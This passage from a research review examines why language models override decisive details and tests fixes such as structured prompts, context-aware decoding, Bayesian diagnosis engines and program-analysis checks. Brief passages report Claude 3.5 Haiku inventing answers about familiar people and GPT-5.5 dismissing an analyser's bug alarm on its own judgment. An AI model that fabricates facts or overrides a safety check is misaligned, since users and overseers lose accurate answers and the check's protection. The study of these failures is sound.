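A probe can find only what a researcher decides to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for patterns in activations without labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations by adding together a few of them. Training balances two aims:

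loss = reconstruction error + λ × feature activity

The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages using many features at once. After training, researchers read the passages in which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "invoices".

Rare features should be harder to find, because training minimises the average loss over a large body of text. If a feature reduces error by e whenever its concept appears, and the concept appears in a fraction f of tokens, the feature lowers the average error by f × e. Suppose, for illustration, that invoices come up in one token in 10,000 and changed account numbers in one in 10 million. If both features reduce error equally when active, the invoice feature lowers the average 1,000 times as much. A dictionary with limited space will therefore tend to include invoices and leave out changed account numbers.

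The autoencoder may then represent the changed number through features for invoices, banks and digits, or lose it in the reconstruction error. Failing to find a feature for the detail is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't represent it. A larger dictionary, or training text with more of the rare cases, should help. Barez and colleagues also note that some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

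An attribution graph links features across a model's layers to show how they contribute to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. They found that the model tends to decline to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the requested fact, the suppression can lead it to make up an answer. Here a familiar pattern overrides caution, which is similar to the invoice problem, except that the invoice prompt contains the decisive fact. The graphs are built from learned features, so they may miss a rare detail that has no feature of its own.

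### From small models to everyday use

Most of these patching experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and size can change the result. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how the last word of one line of verse influences the rhyme in the next. In one example, patching between a line ending in "bliss" and one ending in "joy" led the model to end the next line with "toy". Across Alibaba's Qwen3 family, patching the last word had little clear effect in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but it was effective at 4 billion and stronger at 14 and 32 billion.

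The prompts are also much simpler than most real requests, usually a few lines long with one changed word and two possible answers. In a long file, the detail competes for attention with thousands of other tokens. A reasoning model may write hundreds of steps and could lose the detail in one and recover it in another, so a single measurement at the end of the prompt would miss most of what happens.

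These studies show that a model can register information and still give an answer that contradicts it, but not how often this explains errors in everyday advice. They also provide no internal evidence about ChatGPT Health's medical errors, because outsiders cannot inspect its activations. For the invoice, a researcher could run an open model on two files that differ only in the account number and patch activations between the two runs. Both account numbers would have to split into the same number of tokens so that the rest of the text lined up. Abdelsalam and colleagues expect such clean pairs to be hard to find in larger software projects, where a conflict may be spread over several functions, and the same is probably true of a real company's accounts.

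## Attempts to make models use the detail

Developers can try to stop a model from overriding details without knowing where inside the model the error arises. They usually start with the prompt. Other attempts change how the model chooses its words, what it learns in training, or whether it makes the final decision. A fair test of any method has to count both misses and false alarms.

### A structured prompt for the car-wash question

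Jo noticed that InterviewMate, a system that coaches people through job interviews, answered "drive" to the car-wash question when ordinary chat assistants answered "walk". To find out which part of its prompt was responsible, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six different prompts, 20 times each, at a distance of 100 metres:

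| What the prompt contained | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the STAR method | 17 of 20 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| The role, STAR, the facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The model had to work through the four headings of STAR (situation, task, action and result), a standard formula for answering interview questions. This helped much more than supplying facts, including that the car was parked in the user's driveway.

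Jo attributes the correct answers to the "task" heading. In all 17 correct answers, the model wrote a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it wrote a task about the person. Once the model has written a sentence about moving the car, it can use that sentence when choosing between walking and driving. But a model that was already likely to choose driving might also be more likely to write such a sentence. Swapping the task sentences between answers and letting the model continue would test whether they affect the choice.

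The prompt's other parts made little detectable difference in 20 trials, since the last two rows of the table differ by only one answer. Jo did not measure false alarms, so a general tendency to answer "drive" could explain some of the gain.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the ten-line STAR prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same STAR instructions were part of InterviewMate's full prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

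The explanation is plausible, but Jo compared whole prompts and never removed that instruction alone. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which could change its answers in other ways. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so some of the perfect score may be due to the newer model. It also had no partner question, so it again did not measure false alarms.

### Four prompts on validated pairs

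Li and colleagues tested similar instructions on the CORE-100 pairs, which measure false alarms as well as misses. They fixed their analysis in advance for three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and break the goal into steps or resources. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most salient resource or place was missing and check whether the answer would still work. They analysed this one separately because it hints at the contrast the pairs measure.

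The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity:

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine something missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 planned comparisons was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07). Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

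The fourth instruction raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 0.31, from 0.12 to about 0.43. Its accuracy on prompts where the constraint did apply fell by only 0.003, so the instruction would have looked harmless in a test that used only those prompts. Over-activation rose much less in GPT-OSS-120B and did not clearly change in the other two models.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active constraint, so a prompt could improve it only by reducing false alarms. GPT-5.4 is a better test of whether prompts help models notice constraints, because it missed more than half of the presence constraints. Each of the four instructions raised its accuracy on active prompts by only 0.004. Listing conditions helps only if the model includes the car. When Li and colleagues stated the constraint themselves, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 97.0%.

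These results don't contradict Jo's, because a prompt can greatly change one model's answers to one question but have little effect across 100 scenarios. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording of each instruction, on four models. Their confidence intervals rule out large gains but not small ones.

The instruction to list conditions had earlier looked like a success on the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where Li and colleagues counted a prompt as solved only if all ten answers were correct:

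| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

The instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score by 6.6 points by improving its results on prompts without a constraint. It made the model worse on prompts with a constraint, the ones it was meant to improve. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so pooling them doesn't explain its gain. On the validated pairs, however, the same instruction left GPT-5.4's misses almost unchanged and raised its over-activation by 0.049.

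The ten-answer rule may explain part of this discrepancy because it magnifies small changes in accuracy. If a model's answers were independent, raising its accuracy per answer from 95% to 97% would raise the share of prompts with ten correct answers from 60% to 74%. The two benchmarks also differ in how closely their pairs match and how they grade answers, and Li and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences.

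### Advice for a patient or a surgeon

The intended reader of an answer can also affect whether a model acts on a danger sign. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, gave ChatGPT 80 invented cases in January 2026, when its interface showed the label "GPT-5.2 Instant". Of these, 24 contained a danger sign, or "red flag", pointing to something such as an infected joint or a loss of circulation. The model answered each case three times, once for the patient, once for a general physician and once for an orthopaedic surgeon:

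| Intended reader | Red-flag cases without timely urgent advice |
|---|---|
| Patient | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| General physician | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

The difference between the patient and surgeon versions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the difference between the patient and general physician versions was not significant. The prompts also differed in more than the intended reader. The surgeon's version asked whether "urgent escalation" was indicated, and the patient's version asked for friendly language, which may encourage reassurance.

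Gökmen and colleagues did count false alarms. ChatGPT wrongly sent the patient to an emergency department in 3 of the 56 non-urgent cases, but the study doesn't report these by prompt or explain how it combined the three answers to each case. If a false alarm under any prompt counted, the surgeon's prompt produced at most three, too few for a general lean towards urgency to explain its better results. Otherwise, such a lean remains a possible explanation.

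The study also had 20 pairs of cases that differed in one fact, such as a fever or a history of cancer. In six pairs, the advice did not change as it should have, mostly because the model failed to treat the case with the red flag as more urgent. The study does not report whether the surgeon's prompt made this less common. A developer could have the model write an assessment for a surgeon first and then rewrite it for the patient, but that approach would need to be tested separately.

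### Filtering the input

Another approach is to remove irrelevant text from the prompt before the model answers. In System 2 Attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar introduced in 2023, one call to a language model rewrites the prompt to keep only the relevant parts, and a second call answers from the rewritten version. The method improved answers to questions that came with a misleading opinion and to arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence. Shi and colleagues had found that simply instructing the model to ignore irrelevant information also helped with such arithmetic problems.

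These tests measure how well a model resists distractors, but not whether the filter also removes decisive details, which are especially likely to be dropped because they fit poorly with the rest of the case. If the first call drops the new account number from one invoice in ten, the second call can't use it on those invoices. The filter therefore needs the same judgement of relevance that the model lacked.

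*Tagging-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 method for long documents, reduces this risk by adding labels to the text without deleting any of it. The labels can still draw the model's attention to the wrong passages, and the model may find a detail without giving it proper weight.

### Amplifying the detail during decoding

A developer with access to a model's probabilities can strengthen the influence of a detail directly. Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed context-aware decoding in 2023. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the supplied context and once without it. The method then scores each token *y* as

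score(y) = (1 + α) × log p(y | with context) − α × log p(y | without context)

and converts the scores back into probabilities. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. For a choice between two answers, subtracting one score from the other gives

new log-odds = log-odds with context + α × (log-odds with context − log-odds without context)

The term in brackets is the shift that the context caused, so the method multiplies that shift by 1 + α.

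Applied to the invented figures for the invoice, with only the detail itself removed from the second calculation and α = 1, the method has these effects on the model's estimate of fraud:

| What the model does with the detail | Log-odds without it | Log-odds with it | New log-odds | New estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new account number half its weight | −6.9 | −3.8 | −0.7 | 33% | 33% |
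| Gives the new account number its full weight | −6.9 | −0.7 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 33% |
| Ignores the new account number | −6.9 | −6.9 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 33% |
| Treats the sister's story as evidence | −6.9 | −3.8 | −0.7 | 33% | 0.1% |

The method fully corrects the first error but turns a correct estimate in the second row into one that is far too high. It can't help when the detail doesn't change the model's estimate, because there is no shift to multiply. It also amplifies irrelevant details as much as decisive ones.

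No single value of α suits every case. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's log-odds of walking were 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, so the change of errand shifted its preference towards driving by 3.5. If the coffee-shop prompt is used as the version without the detail, α would have to exceed 1.4 before the model chose driving. GPT-OSS-120B already chose driving, so it needed no correction.

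Someone also has to decide what to remove for the second calculation. The original method removes the whole supplied document, which for the invoice would amplify the familiar supplier and the matching amount along with the new account number.

*AdaCAD* (2025) sets α separately at each token, because a fixed value can lower accuracy when the context and the model's memory agree. It sets α to the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduces needless corrections, but it isn't designed for a detail that the model underweights. If the new account number raises the estimate of fraud from 0.1% to 2%, the two sets of probabilities are nearly identical. The formula gives an α of about 0.01, and the estimate stays at about 2%.

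Most tests of context-aware decoding use documents that contradict a memorised fact and count the document as correct, so they measure whether a model follows its context. *AdaCAD* also tests whether the method harms answers when the document and the model's memory agree, but this doesn't measure how often irrelevant details wrongly change an answer. Context-aware decoding roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to process two versions of the prompt.

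### Training on pairs and distractors

Paired training examples can make a surface cue useless. Suppose every example about a short trip to wash a car is paired with one about a short trip for coffee. The short distance then appears equally often with "drive" and "walk", so only the errand can help the model predict the answer in these examples.

In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, but classifiers trained on both versions did well on both. Testing on both versions also measured false alarms, since a classifier that leaned towards one answer would have failed on reviews with the opposite sentiment.

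Results on new kinds of text have been less consistent. Joshi and He argued in 2022 that this is partly because people tend to change the same few features of a text, so a model trained on their edits can learn to neglect other features that matter elsewhere. For example, training a model on pairs of invoices with old and new account numbers might improve only its handling of account numbers.

Training on distractors has a similar limit. In a 2025 study, Yang and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant quantities. The models became more accurate on problems like those in the training set and on problems that needed more steps, but the longer problems came from the same generator, so they weren't a new kind of problem. The study counted false alarms, meaning errors caused by irrelevant quantities, but didn't test whether the trained models had also become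 more likely to ignore an odd but relevant fact.

Researchers could run a stricter test by training a model on pairs from four of the five constraint families and measuring its selectivity on the fifth. If training on pairs about shop opening hours and heavy furniture also reduced car-wash errors, the model would have learned something more general than a list of exceptions. CORE-100 has too few pairs for both training and testing, so researchers would need to write and validate new ones.

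### Leaving the diagnosis to a Bayesian engine

The simplest way to stop a model from disregarding a changed account number on an invoice is to have a short program check the number instead. The model only reads the invoice, and the program compares the account number with the one on file and holds the payment if they differ. This works because someone anticipated that the number might change and wrote a rule for it.

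Medical diagnosis involves too many details for a single rule. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a language model and a program that applies Bayes' rule. The language model turns each patient reply into a finding, such as "fever: yes", and a confidence level. The program stores a prior probability for each disease and the probability of each finding given each disease. After every reply, it updates the disease probabilities and picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. It gives a diagnosis once one disease's probability passes a chosen threshold, and abstains if none does before the questions run out.

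The main test used simulated patients with 49 possible diseases. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct when the small model GPT-5.4-nano worked with the Bayesian program, and when the larger GPT-5.4 ran the whole consultation alone. Abstentions count as errors:

| Diseases | Patients | MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% |
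| Rare | 13 | 69% | 54% |
| All | 50 | 78% | 60% |

These figures give little support to Kesmen and colleagues' argument that GPT-5.4 does poorly on rare diseases because of the frequency bias in its training text. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on rare diseases as on common ones, and MoBayes had its largest advantage on the common ones. On the rare diseases, MoBayes made nine correct diagnoses and GPT-5.4 made seven. That difference of two patients could easily be chance, since different parts of the paper report overall scores between 70% and 78% for what appears to be the same version of MoBayes.

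MoBayes also had better information, because its probabilities came from about a million records in the same synthetic collection as the test patients. To remove this advantage, Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the probabilities for 18 diseases, and tested both systems on patients that GPT-5.4 had also generated. MoBayes then diagnosed 70% correctly and GPT-5.4 alone 72%. In the equivalent test with Google's models, the scores were 64% and 70%. On a measure that combines accuracy with willingness to diagnose, MoBayes did better on rare diseases in both tests and worse on common ones.

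The Bayesian program's diagnoses still depend on the base rate, or prior, chosen for each disease. When Kesmen and colleagues gave every disease the same prior, correct diagnoses of rare diseases rose from 8 to 10 of 13, while those of diseases of medium frequency fell from 13 to 11 of 17. Unlike in an ordinary language model, the prior is a number that a hospital can inspect and change.

The threshold offers similar control. With no threshold, MoBayes diagnosed every patient and was right 78% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, it diagnosed 64% of patients and was right about 88% of those. Every simulated patient had one of the listed diseases, so the study doesn't measure how often MoBayes would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

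The language model can still introduce errors. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses made with six small models. In 41 of these cases, the conversation had produced more than two findings that were not in the patient's record. The model playing the patient may have invented some of them. The program then weighed the false details correctly and so reached a wrong diagnosis.

A consultation with GPT-5.4-nano and MoBayes cost about 1.4 cents, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4 alone. But MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases on its list, and it can't use information that a patient volunteers in reply to a different question. If a patient who is asked about a cough mentions a numb leg, the program never receives that detail, even if it would decide the diagnosis.

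### Checking a model's assumptions with program analysis

In software, another program can check a model's reasoning more strictly. Static analysers search code for possible bugs without running it, and most of their warnings are false. Developers have begun to use language models to discard the false warnings, which saves programmers' time but hides a bug if the model discards a true one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in an Android audio driver that looks like a false warning. The code writes to a list with 16 places, but first checks the count and rejects anything above 16. The decisive detail is the count's type, a 64-bit number that can be negative and that the code later cuts to 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is less than 16, then becomes 17 and makes the code write past the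 end of the list. A language-model filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

The EVIDENT system has the language model write a small program, called a harness, that sets up the relevant part of the driver. An analyser called Eva, rather than the model, then determines whether the error can occur in any run of that program. The model could still write its mistaken assumption into the harness, for example by limiting the count to values from 0 to 16, so EVIDENT requires each relevant number to take every value that its type allows. It also checks that the harness reaches the suspicious code without skipping steps. It discards a warning only if the harness passes these checks and Eva rules out the error.

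The researchers compared EVIDENT with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with an earlier filter called BugLens. All used GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. The last column treats keeping a warning as the exceptional action and subtracts the share of false warnings kept from the share of bugs kept:

| Method | False warnings discarded (of 160) | Bugs discarded (of 40) | Accuracy | Selectivity |
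|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% | 0.33 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% | 0.49 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% | 0.44 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% | 0.64 |

EVIDENT has the highest selectivity but the lowest accuracy, because four-fifths of the warnings are false and discarding them raises accuracy. It kept 21 more false warnings than the more careful version of Codex, but also 11 more warnings about real bugs. That is worthwhile if missing a bug is worse than doing about two unnecessary reviews.

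One prompt in the table did work. When told to avoid missing bugs, Codex kept seven more bugs and only one more false warning, though it still discarded more than a quarter of the bugs. Unlike the prompts on CORE-100, this one specified which error was worse.

Further experiments show why the restrictions matter. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the system discarded nine bugs. When GPT-5.5 had the full system's harnesses and Eva's results but made the final decision itself, it discarded four. In three of those, it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers. In the fourth, it discounted Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe.

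EVIDENT also discarded no bugs with three other language models, although it left 47 warnings unresolved with the weakest. With GPT-5.5, each warning took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, compared with $1.20 for Codex.

Losing none of 40 bugs is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The researchers had also debugged their checks on harnesses that a different model wrote for the same 200 warnings, so new code would be a harder test. The checks cover only some of the ways a harness can differ from the real driver. And the method needs an analyser that can reason about every possible run of a program, but no such tool exists for most questions people ask a chat assistant.
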